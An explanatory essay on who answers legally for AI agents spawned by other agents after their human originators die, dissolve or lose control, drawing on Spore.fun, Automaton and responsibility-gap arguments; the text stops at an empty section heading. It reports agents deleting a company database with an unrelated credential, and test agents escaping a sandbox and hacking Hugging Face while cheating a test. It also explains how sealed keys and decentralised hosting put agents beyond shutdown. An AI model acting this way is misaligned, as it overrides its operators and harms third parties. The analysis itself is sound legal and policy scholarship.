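# Who answers for AI agents created by other AI agents once their human originators are gone

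## Agents that create agents, and how their human originators disappear

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by choosing and taking actions, without a person approving each one. A chatbot answers a question and then waits, whereas an agent asked to organise a conference may search for venues, write to them, open an account with a booking service and pay a deposit, changing its plan as replies come in. The law blog Inside Privacy, reporting on the International AI Safety Report 2026, defines agents as systems that "can plan, reason, and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for registering agents with the state, extends the term to robots and drones, groups of agents acting together, and any agent that another agent has created.

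Agents can start other agents, and some hold money and buy their own computing time. While the person or company behind the first agent is still around, a stranger harmed by an agent knows whom to approach first. Lawyers call that party the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts and who normally answers for it. But people die and companies close, and the software may keep running, along with any other software it has started. Who then answers for the harm it does is unsettled.

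### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers produced by training on text and other data. The model takes in text and puts out more text. Many agents run on the same model, usually by paying the company that operates it, though anyone can download some models and run them on their own machines. Instructions set out the model's role, its goals and what it should avoid. Memory is a store of notes that the agent writes as it works and reads later, which gives it some continuity between sessions. Tools such as a web browser, a programming environment and a payment service connect the model to the world.

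An agent has no passport and so has trouble opening a bank account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cryptocurrency wallet avoids this problem because whoever or whatever holds its secret cryptographic key controls the funds, with no verified human identity required. If the agent's software holds the key, the agent can pay for its own model use and server. The paper gives the condition for self-support as E[R] ≥ C, meaning that expected revenue over some period must at least equal operating cost. That cost includes model use, outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition needs no human sponsor, and one that falls short can still run until its savings are gone.

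These parts are easy to change separately. An operator, or the agent itself, can replace the model and keep the memory and the wallet, or rewrite the instructions and keep everything else. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. They doubt that any general principle determines when one agent has ended and another has begun.

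Starting a second agent is usually simple. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming agent Claude Code, explains the steps. The main agent writes a message describing a task, and the program opens a new session with its own instructions, its own permitted tools and, if the user likes, a cheaper model. The new agent does the work and returns a summary. It may start further agents, but the program withholds the tool for doing so from agents five levels below the main conversation. This creates a delegation chain, in which the user grants authority to the main agent, which grants it to the agents it uses. In Claude Code, a message from one agent never counts as the user's approval of an action that needs permission.

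Qu and colleagues describe a second method, which has no such user at the top. An agent with spare money rents a server from a cloud company, copies its code and settings onto it, and passes on keys, policies and memory. The new instance then earns money, adapts and may reproduce. Real systems already do some of this.

### Four kinds of spawned agent

A "spawned agent" is any agent that another agent has created. Spawned agents differ enough that who could plausibly answer for one depends on what kind it is.

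A temporary helper exists for one task. The Claude Code agents just described are temporary helpers. They work within a user's session and report back, and the program deletes their records after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. It seems natural to attribute a helper's actions to its parent, but it may be harder to prove what the helper did. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose agents, told to speed up the internet connection, break into a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI calls, the helpers that surveyed the routers have been gone for months.

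A copy duplicates some or all of an existing agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that it may include only the model, the model and its instructions, or the model, its instructions and the whole conversation so far. Two full copies are identical at the moment of copying, then begin to differ as they encounter different events and store different memories.

A fork with changes starts from another agent's model, memory or instructions, with some part altered, and then runs separately. The change may be a new goal, different tools or a different model. Anthropic uses "fork" more narrowly, for a helper that inherits the whole conversation and still reports back, but here the word always means an agent that runs separately. Blycha and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's copy from a sub-agent with a different function.

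An independent successor has its own money. Qu and colleagues describe three financial arrangements between a developer and an agent's offspring. All the offspring may draw on one shared wallet, which the developer can empty to cut off their funding. Each may keep a private wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus, as a kind of tax. Or each may control its own wallet and keep everything, which leaves the developer with neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first, because the developer earns money from them, but also expect some people to release fully independent agents as experiments.

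The categories overlap, since an exact copy with its own wallet is also an independent successor. For legal purposes, the wallet probably matters more than the resemblance, because a parent that controls the money can cut off the child. Even a rich agent can be shut down if it runs on a single server, because the host (the business that supplies the computing, payment or network service it needs) can close its account. Qu and colleagues think a family of agents escapes this only when it starts new instances faster than others can take them down.

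A first agent together with every agent descended from it makes up a lineage. A single lineage can contain all four kinds at once.

### Four ways an originator goes

The originator is the human or organisation that started the first agent. A person can die, an organisation can dissolve, and either can lose the keys or abandon the agent. The software keeps running for a somewhat different reason in each case.

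The plainest way for a human originator to disappear is to die. A prepaid server and a cryptocurrency wallet can both keep working after their owner's death. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, stress that no key expires when its holder dies, and that the rules of a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many independent computers, do not distinguish a dead owner's wallet from a sleeping owner's. An agent running on such a network halts when it can no longer pay for its next transaction, but anybody who adds money can restart it, perhaps decades later. Their paper is a work of speculative design centred on an invented technical standard dated 2035, but its account of how wallets behave does not depend on the fiction.

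Some people may want their agents to survive them. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another work of speculative design, a person writes and revises a will for an agent, and tests it by talking with the agent as it would behave after the funeral. Once others attest to the death, the will becomes unchangeable and the treasury passes to the agent, which can use it to commission work and hire further agents. The scheme depends on this attestation because software cannot compute whether someone has died. The person can also choose what counts as death, with options that include "key" death as well as cardiac, brain, legal and social death.

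A company ceases to exist when it is dissolved. Before then, a liquidator normally gathers its assets, sells them, pays the creditors and distributes any remainder. The liquidator works from records, and an agent created by another agent, with a wallet in nobody's name, may not appear in them. If it doesn't, nobody sells it or cancels its server. Looser organisations may never formally end. Hu and Fangting give the example of a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that manages shared funds through members' votes on a blockchain) whose members stop voting.

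An originator who loses an agent's keys is still alive and perhaps wealthy, but cannot give the agent orders. They may have forgotten a recovery phrase or had a disk break, or they may have chosen to give up control. Hu and Fangting describe secure hardware in which an agent generates and seals its own keys, so that no outsider can extract them, including the person who deployed it. That person never had the keys to lose, though the two cases look alike to a victim. In either case, a court can still summon the originator, who cannot obey an order to switch the agent off.

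An originator who abandons an agent can still stop it but has no inclination to. Abandonment is the only kind of disappearance for which there are figures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 information technology and security professionals in January 2026. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 82% had discovered agents they did not know about in the previous year. Many agents outlast their intended use and keep their permissions and credentials. Token Security, which sells products for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The general picture is plausible, because organizations also have trouble keeping track of old software accounts.

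Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" when its owner leaves the organisation or changes jobs, because nobody then manages its settings or its compliance. Administrators can use Microsoft's control panel for business customers to give the agent a new owner, block it or, in some cases, permanently delete it. Such an agent lacks an owner only in the organisation's records, since the organisation still exists, can pay damages and can switch the agent off. There is much less evidence about agents that are ownerless in the full sense, which keep running when no living person or existing organisation owns or directs them. Hu and Fangting base their argument on how the technology works and do not count agents whose owners have died.

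The separation worsens over time. Hu and Fangting argue that while a principal is present, somebody notices when an agent's behaviour drifts and corrects it. Once the principal is gone, nobody does, while the agent's memory grows, a new model replaces its old one, and markets reward whatever makes money. After a few years, the instructions a person wrote at the start may describe the agent's conduct poorly, and its descendants' conduct even less well.

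### Mara's agents

In an invented case that combines these elements, Mara launches agent A in 2027 through her single-member company. A creates B and C, each with its own wallet, and B creates D, which runs on a different model. Mara dies in 2029. In 2030 the company is dissolved, and its liquidator sells A to Firm F. The list of assets omits B and C. B later shuts down. In 2034 D causes a stranger to lose $900,000.

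| Agent | Creator | Position in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mara's company | In the hands of Firm F since 2030 |
| B | A | Shut down |
| C | A | Running, with $300,000 |
| D | B | Running, with $60,000; caused the loss |

D's own money would cover less than 7% of the loss. D and C together hold $360,000, which would cover 40% and leave the stranger $540,000 short. The delegation chain behind D runs back through B and A to the company and to Mara. By 2034, B has shut down, A has a new owner, the company no longer exists, and Mara has been dead for five years. Mara did not choose the model D runs on, and nothing in the facts suggests she knew D existed.

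### Blame, payment and the power to stop

"Who is responsible for D?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is who is to blame. The answer depends on what somebody did and what they knew or should have known, such as whether Mara was careless to launch an agent that could create others without limit, or whether Firm F should have asked what else A had created. If nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

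Who must pay is a separate question from who is at fault, and the law often makes people pay without finding them at fault. An employer may owe damages for an employee's carelessness despite having supervised the work properly. Conversely, a person may be fully to blame but have too few assets to pay what a court could award, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Arbel and colleagues, who want every agent's acts to be traceable to a human, concede that this human may be dead, penniless, abroad or impossible to find.

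Who can stop an agent depends less on law than on who holds the keys, supplies the computing and controls the money. For an orphaned agent in an ordinary office, the employer plausibly does all three. In Mara's case, no single party does. Mara, who began the lineage, is dead. C has most of the money, but nothing in the facts connects it with the loss. Firm F can switch off A, but that would not affect D. The host that rents D its server has probably never heard of Mara, but it could shut D down immediately if D runs nowhere else. A judgment against Firm F might compensate the stranger but leave D running. Closing D's server account might prevent further losses, but if only D's software held the key, it might also put the $60,000 out of everyone's reach.

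## What self-funding and self-copying agents have done so far

Developers have already built agents that hold money, pay for their own computing and create child agents. The best-documented case is Spore.fun, an experiment in which 14 agents across five generations funded themselves with the proceeds of cryptocurrency tokens. The published studies describe no lineage that kept running after its originator died, dissolved or lost control of it, although such a lineage would be easy to miss.

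### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which sells computing through a blockchain, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied it for four months. They collected 17,214 posts that the first agent made on the social network X, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain, and held two interviews with the developers.

Each agent began by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy for amusement or in the hope that others will pay more for it. Money from early buyers paid for the agent's server, and the agent posted jokes and price news on X to keep people interested. When the token's total valuation (price times number of tokens) reached $500,000, the agent could create a child agent. The software then made a wallet and issued a token for the child, and copied the parent's settings with a few random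 changes, for example to how often the child posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

A token's market value overstates what its agent could spend. On 18 May 2025 the first agent's token was valued at $1.1 million, but the agent's wallet held $114,072, which is still nearly twice what D holds in Mara's case.

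The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped and only the first agent was still running. Hu and Rong do not say why each one stopped, but they describe "snipers", traders or automated programs that watched the wallets paying for new launches and bought up a child's tokens the moment they went on sale. This drove off ordinary buyers and left the child without funds. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice in response, first to spread the money over seven trial launches and then to abandon any launch where the early buying looked suspicious. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which presumably refers to a first round of child launches, since the original agent survived.

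Adam and Eve started from identical code and soon diverged. After about two weeks of separate conversations on X, a developer proposed letting the public contribute "community DNA" to their children. Adam posted that it wanted no such features in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then set different rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch their tokens with no protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept proposals from people and reserve fixed shares of their money for particular uses. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different stored memories and add that nobody could reproduce it exactly, because the model's output is partly random. With only two agents, it is hard to separate the effects of memory and chance. Because a human turned the agents' posts into policy, anyone who lost money through Adam's branch could have sought redress from Tong first.

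Strangers could also change how an agent behaved. Trolls repeated an insult until the first agent began to echo it. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents. One recalled that spammers kept mentioning "Betty's token" to a Spore.fun agent until it believed it owned the token. A harmful act by such an agent might result more from strangers' messages than from anything its developers wrote.

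The market for the original token has since almost disappeared. In late November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* put its total value at about $61,600, down 99.92% from its peak on 1 January 2025, with less than seven cents' worth traded in a day. Trading on that scale could not pay for a server, but the first agent might have savings, so these figures do not show whether it is still running.

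### Automaton and other systems without a track record

Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software for agents that must pay their own costs. The person launching an agent gives it a name and a "genesis prompt", its first instruction. The agent then creates its own cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to sign up for computing and starts work. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

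A successful agent can start a child agent by opening a new virtual computer, funding the child's wallet and writing its genesis prompt. A human therefore writes only the first prompt in the lineage, and agents write the rest.

Every child also inherits a "constitution" of three ranked laws. The first forbids harm, even if obeying it means the agent runs out of money. The second requires the agent to support itself by honest work, and the third forbids deception. An agent may edit its own code but not these laws, which would still apply after the creator's death. But this restriction binds only the agent, and anybody can copy the software and delete the laws before launching a new agent. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* also objects that a constitution is not alignment, because a written rule does not guarantee the conduct it describes.

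The software records which agent created which, lets parent and child agents exchange messages, and enters each agent in a public register on a blockchain. The creator has the right to audit every change an agent makes to itself. If Mara's agents had kept a record of which agent created which, her company's liquidator might have found B and C. Conway Research does not explain whether the public entry names an agent's parent, so the link could still be lost with the parent's files.

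Conway Research advertises Automaton as needing no human operator, but the agents run on Conway Cloud, whose servers the project's creator buys. One business can therefore switch them off, whether or not it has a legal duty to. The project's public description gives no figures for how many agents have run, what they have earned or whether any has created a child agent, though such figures may exist elsewhere. Automaton is evidence that people can program agents to fund and copy themselves, but it is unclear whether any agent has done both at a profit.

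Other projects have stopped at a similar point. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) reports a 2022 run of a program that copied itself on a test network, where the currency has no value. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that, once a human starts the first one, rent servers with Bitcoin and pass economic settings to their offspring. Its developers tested the finished code on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before a full live launch. Such a test can show that the code works, but the agents might do worse when they face real competitors and suspicious hosts.

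Agents seem to find it harder to earn money than to spend it. *OpenLife* (2026), an observational study of agents running in the open, found that they had almost no way to earn money and started little work on their own initiative. Qu and colleagues' condition for self-support, that expected revenue must cover costs, is therefore hard to meet with ordinary work. Spore.fun met it for a while by selling tokens in a speculative boom. Its results may understate what an agent could earn today, because its agents used models from around the start of 2025 and newer ones are much more capable, but the more recent findings in *OpenLife* are still discouraging.

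An agent can also spread without earning anything, by copying itself onto machines it does not pay for. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months from being able to do this outside data centres. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports on earlier laboratory tests by the research group Palisade and quotes a security specialist who expected much less impressive results on a monitored business network.

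### Why a deployer may be unable to stop an agent

Some developers want to be unable to interfere with their agents. People who invest in an agent worry that whoever launched it will take the money and vanish, and several of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed saw letting the agent hold its own keys as the remedy.

The main tool is a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware in which an agent can seal its own keys. The machine's owner and the cloud company cannot read or alter a program running there. The processor can also issue a signed proof of which program is running, so outsiders can check that the deployer has not added a back door. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an early example, an agent with exclusive control of its own X account.

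Someone with physical access to a sealed processor can still switch it off, so developers combine it with two other technologies. A program stored on a blockchain runs on thousands of computers at once, and its author cannot change it later unless they reserved that power at the start. Decentralised computing markets let anyone, including a piece of software, rent machines from many independent owners who cannot see what they are running. With all three, the deployer has no key to use or account to cancel, and an owner who shuts down a machine stops only what runs on it.

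Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, conclude that nobody may be able to carry out an order to shut such an agent down. They place the Spore.fun experiment near this extreme and write that even its original developers could not terminate its agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* also cites Spore.fun as a case with "no human able to reach in and stop them".

Hu and Rong's own field study contradicts this, reporting that the developers had a "kill switch" and could end any agent at will. One developer told Hu and colleagues that if the value of an agent's token fell for two weeks, the server stopped running that agent. This account is specific and first-hand, so it deserves more weight than the general description in *Sovereign Agents*. The two are partly compatible, because sealed hardware keeps a program secret and intact but does not force anyone to keep the machine switched on.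 Spore.fun's developers could stop an agent without being able to read its keys. Any money in the stopped agent's wallet might then be stranded, as D's $60,000 could be.

So whether a deployer keeps control depends largely on choices made before launch. The same developer described a key management system that can let one person, several people acting together or a members' vote approve changes to an agent, but a deployer can leave all of this out. Another interviewee warned that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside sealed hardware unless somebody builds it in from the start, and that it is also hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and will not restart elsewhere.

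Even an agent with no kill switch needs things that people control. The table lists what Spore.fun's agents relied on, according to the field study and *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), which describes the votes on child agents' traits.

| What the agent needed | Who controlled it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A running server | Spore.fun's developers | Use the kill switch |
| An account on X | X | Limit it to 2,400 posts a day, or suspend it |
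| Income | Buyers of its token | Stop buying |
| Safe launches for its children | Spore.fun's developers | Rewrite the launch procedure |
| Traits for its children | Holders of the parent's token | Vote on proposals |

Most agents are easier to stop than these. One developer told Hu and colleagues that an agent built entirely on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most current agents stop working once someone cuts off their data or their access to outside services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining the two technologies, likewise points out that an agent with a wallet still depends on whoever operates its model or its servers.

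Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created as performance art, shows that an agent can acquire wealth without becoming independent. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its supporters launched a token that briefly reached a valuation of $1 billion. But X could have closed its account at any time. Ayrey considered putting its assets into a charitable trust, which was possible only because he was still around to set one up.

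### Whether any lineage has outlived its originator

Spore.fun's originators, Tong and his colleagues, stayed involved throughout, patching the software and setting the rules. All 13 descendant agents stopped within five months of the launch. The agents researchers have observed raised money, paid for servers and created new agents while their makers watched. Automaton and the Bitcoin-funded servers exist as code, but there is no published record of either running independently for long.

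No agent has yet carried on for years after its owner's death. Hu and Fangting say that the self-funding agents they describe are not hypothetical, and Spore.fun is evidence of this, but they place the spread of agents with dead owners in a speculative future. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* comments on a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which agents went rogue but did not copy their models elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computing. The essay also places agents that can do without a human owner in the future, and expects them to arrive "sooner or later".

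The evidence is also narrow. Botao Amber Hu wrote or co-wrote the field study, the interviews, *Sovereign Agents* and the inheritance paper, and all four draw on Spore.fun. More independent studies might find longer-lived agents, but they might also miss them, because an agent whose owner has died has nobody to report on it. Companies often discover agents on their own networks that they did not know they had. A hosting company would have little reason to ask who owned an agent that rented a cheap server and paid on time.

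## The argument that no one is responsible, premise by premise

When D causes a loss in 2034, with Mara dead and her company dissolved, it is tempting to conclude that nobody is responsible. Philosophers have defended similar conclusions about learning machines for more than twenty years. Applied to a lineage of agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and could foresee it.
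2. The originator neither controlled the distant descendant that did the harm nor could foresee what it would do.
3. The agents themselves, both the one that did the harm and those that led to its creation, cannot be responsible.
4. No other person fills the role.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. It may also be that no one is to blame for the harm but someone still has to pay for it.

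### Where the argument comes from

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. People ordinarily blame the operator who misuses a machine, or the manufacturer who builds it badly. Matthias argued that this is fair only while somebody can know and control what the machine will do. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms it cannot fairly blame on anyone.

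Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) added an argument by elimination. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and ruled out each party that might be responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the commanding officer cannot control its choices, and the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four gaps in responsibility: nobody may be culpable, nobody may be able to explain to the victim why the harm happened, public bodies may be unable to explain their decisions to citizens, and nobody may see preventing the harm as their job. They reject the views that the problem is intractable and that it is imaginary. The fourth gap may matter most in D's case, because nobody was watching D or its parent from 2030 at the latest.

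Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, extend the argument to agents without owners. In their example, which resembles Mara's case, a self-funding AI system does harm years after its owner's death, and a search for a responsible person finds nobody. They expect such cases to become common, and not only among criminals. People might trust an agent to settle disputes and keep using it after its owner dies, until changes in the agent or the world make it harmful. They think requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian would not help, because the owner can die too.

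### Whether responsibility requires control

Strict liability, which makes people pay without proof of fault, is a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires control. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English judges made a mill owner pay when water from his new reservoir broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had hired competent people to build it and did not know about the shafts. Many legal systems treat the keepers of dangerous animals similarly.

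Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed a scheme for AI based on medieval English animal law. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that it sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody can answer for them. A city government's chatbot is a Pomeranian, and an AI system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull, dangerous but with an owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified is a fox. A dangerous system with no owner is a wolf, and medieval communities killed wolves. D is a wolf by 2034, but it descends from A, which had an owner throughout. Liability for a dangerous animal's escape would therefore fall on Mara's company, if it still existed.

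A defender of the gap can reply that strict liability settles who pays but does not answer Matthias's point about blame. That seems right, and it is also uncertain whether courts would apply strict liability here. American courts mostly reserve it for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take care. Using an AI agent is now common, but launching one that funds and copies itself is still unusual, so a court could plausibly treat the two differently.

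People can also be to blame for an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Mara controlled A in 2027, and if she let it give its children wallets that she could not empty, her later lack of control was partly her own doing. Developers who seal an agent's keys to reassure investors give up control on purpose, so they can hardly use that as an excuse.

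The philosopher Manuel Vargas has a good objection to tracing blame backwards like this. He imagines Jeff, who deliberately becomes a jerk as a teenager to be popular and, many years later, is needlessly rude when he lays off his employees. The teenager controlled the original choice but could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Likewise, if blame for D's act goes back to 2027, it depends on what Mara could have foreseen then.

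### Foresight across generations

Courts do not usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from paraffin lamps, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

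AI agents often cause familiar kinds of harm in surprising ways. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Few people would have predicted those steps, but it is much easier to predict that an agent with access to a powerful credential might destroy data.

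A larger incident followed in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a security test, according to Farrar. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI could not have predicted which flaw its agents would exploit, but the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual protections, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already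 got out. It has yet to prove this in court.

The distinction between acts and kinds matters more as a lineage grows. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of ever causing serious harm, independently of the others. In a lineage of 14 agents, the size of Spore.fun's, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 13% (1 − 0.99¹⁴). With 300 agents, it is 95%. So an originator has more reason to expect serious harm from some descendant as the lineage grows, even though it becomes harder to predict what any particular one will do. Real agents are not independent, and those that share a model will tend to make the same mistakes. That would make a harm-free lineage somewhat more likely than these figures suggest, but it would also raise the chance that several agents cause harm together.

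Allowing unlimited spawning may itself be careless. To judge carelessness, American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If Mara's lineage had even a 1% chance of causing a $900,000 loss, the expected loss was $9,000. A limit on spawning might have taken her an afternoon to set up, and she would have lost whatever the extra agents would have earned. Claude Code already has such a limit, so the precaution is realistic.

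Yet a limit like Claude Code's would not have prevented this loss, because it allows five levels of agents and D is only two levels below A. A careless person is generally liable only if care would have avoided the harm, so allowing unlimited spawning might be a fault without making Mara liable for the $900,000. It would make more sense to blame her for launching agents that could keep spending unsupervised. If every wallet in the lineage had been set to freeze unless a living person renewed its permission each year, D would probably have stopped well before 2034 or never existed.

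A defender of the responsibility gap can object that "some descendant will cause some loss" is too broad to count as foresight. By that standard, every inventor foresees every harm the invention causes. Parents can also predict that, among enough descendants, one will commit a crime, and nobody blames great-grandparents for it. The objection is serious, but the comparison with families works against the rest of the argument. We excuse great-grandparents largely because their descendants grow up to be responsible for themselves. If agents can never be responsible, as the third premise holds, then an originator looks more like someone who has released a breeding population of dangerous animals than like an ancestor.

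The test's result for Mara depends on what D did. If D broke into a company's network to copy data it could sell, Mara could have foreseen that kind of harm, because she launched A in 2027, after the Hugging Face attack had become public. If D instead placed ordinary buy orders that happened to set off a fault in another firm's trading software, it is much harder to say that she should have expected this, and the claim that she lacked foresight may well be true. In either case, it does not matter much that D runs on a different model, because agents such as Automaton change models to save money and a careful originator would expect that.

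### Whether the agents can be responsible

Leibo and colleagues would let courts treat an ownerless agent as the defendant, much as maritime courts can seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. They base the case for sanctions on useful effects, such as deterring other agents, correcting the faulty one or removing it from service, and set aside whether the agent is conscious or understands what it did. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom they cite, argue that an agent with property can be deterred because it has something to lose.

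Sparrow's objection still applies to blame. A program can lower its spending in response to fines without deserving them. People who want somebody to feel remorse for the $900,000 loss will not get that from D. Leibo and colleagues would probably accept this and say that remorse was never the practical problem.

Deterring D is difficult too. It holds $60,000, so that is the most it can lose, even if it causes a $900,000 loss. An agent can also copy itself and obtain new credentials before a court acts, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a "phoenix company" that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. B, which created D, has already shut down and has nothing left to lose. A court might be able to sanction D, but that would do little to repay the stranger, and sanctions work only if somebody can tie the agent to a lasting identity.

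### The people still alive

The premise that no other person fills the role is the weakest of the four, because quite a few people and businesses are still connected with D after Mara's death.

| Candidate | Connection with D | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm F | Owns A, which created D's parent | Bought only A and may not have known about B |
| The company's liquidator | Left B and C off the list of assets | May have had no record that they existed |
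| D's host | Rents D its server and can close the account | Had no reason to suspect D before the loss |
| The developer of D's model | Made the model D runs on | Supplies it for general use and may never have heard of Mara |
| D's customers | Supplied D's money | May have paid for a lawful service |
| Mara's heirs | May have inherited money the lineage earned | Did nothing wrong themselves |

None of these candidates clearly had both control and foresight before the loss. Leibo and colleagues worry that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it "loses its bite", an idea they take from Helen Nissenbaum's work on computing. A victim who can sue six parties that each contributed a little may be no better off than one who can sue nobody, especially if each suit costs more than it is likely to recover. But lawmakers can choose one of those contributors and give it a clearer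 duty, which they couldn't do if there were none.

Before the loss, the host had an ordinary customer that paid its bills, but once the stranger complains, it also has a specific warning and a simple means of stopping D. If it does nothing and D causes a second loss, the host had both control and foresight, and the premise is false even on the strictest view of what responsibility requires. So the argument may hold for the first loss of $900,000 but fail for any loss after the complaint.

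The developer of D's model is the candidate most likely to have money. Leibo and colleagues point out that large models are expensive to train and come from a small number of identifiable companies. They assume that other rules already govern those companies. That looks optimistic, because *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially concerning model developers.

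### How officials treat the "rogue" agent

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. The law does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another party was at fault.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* that in September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned that human operators, rather than their tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to autonomous agents' actions but that criminal hacking laws may not. The main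 federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and a company whose agent breaks in against its wishes may not have intended any.

Zweifel-Keegan also recalls that two years earlier Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson thought it wrong to penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose product. That view is compatible with his warning to operators, since a company that runs its own agents is not in Rytr's position. But D no longer has an operator, and the developer of its model might be in Rytr's position.

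California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint describes two and a half days of coordinated activity by hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of this activity only when Hugging Face told it. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Boone reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

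OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a company spokesman said OpenAI had made a transparent effort to understand the problem and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for something every major laboratory has found. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it can also count against OpenAI, because a laboratory can foresee a problem that every laboratory has found.

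It is still unclear whether existing law is enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, while experts doubt that current US law covers rogue agents and members of Congress are drafting bills. Relying on lawsuits only works if there is someone to sue, such as OpenAI, which has offices, money and lawyers, and which a judge can order to change how it tests its models.

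These measures achieve much less in Mara's case. Assembly Bill 316 would prevent Firm F from arguing in its defence that its AI acted on its own, but the AI Firm F used was A, which did not cause the loss. The bill would also deny that defence to the developer of D's model, though the developer could still argue that it could not have foreseen what B would do with the model. The California complaint lists "Does 1–100" alongside OpenAI, as standard placeholders for defendants whose names the plaintiff does not yet know. The stranger could sue a Doe as D's operator, but would eventually have to name a real person or organisation.

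## Delegated authority, estates and product liability after the originator is gone

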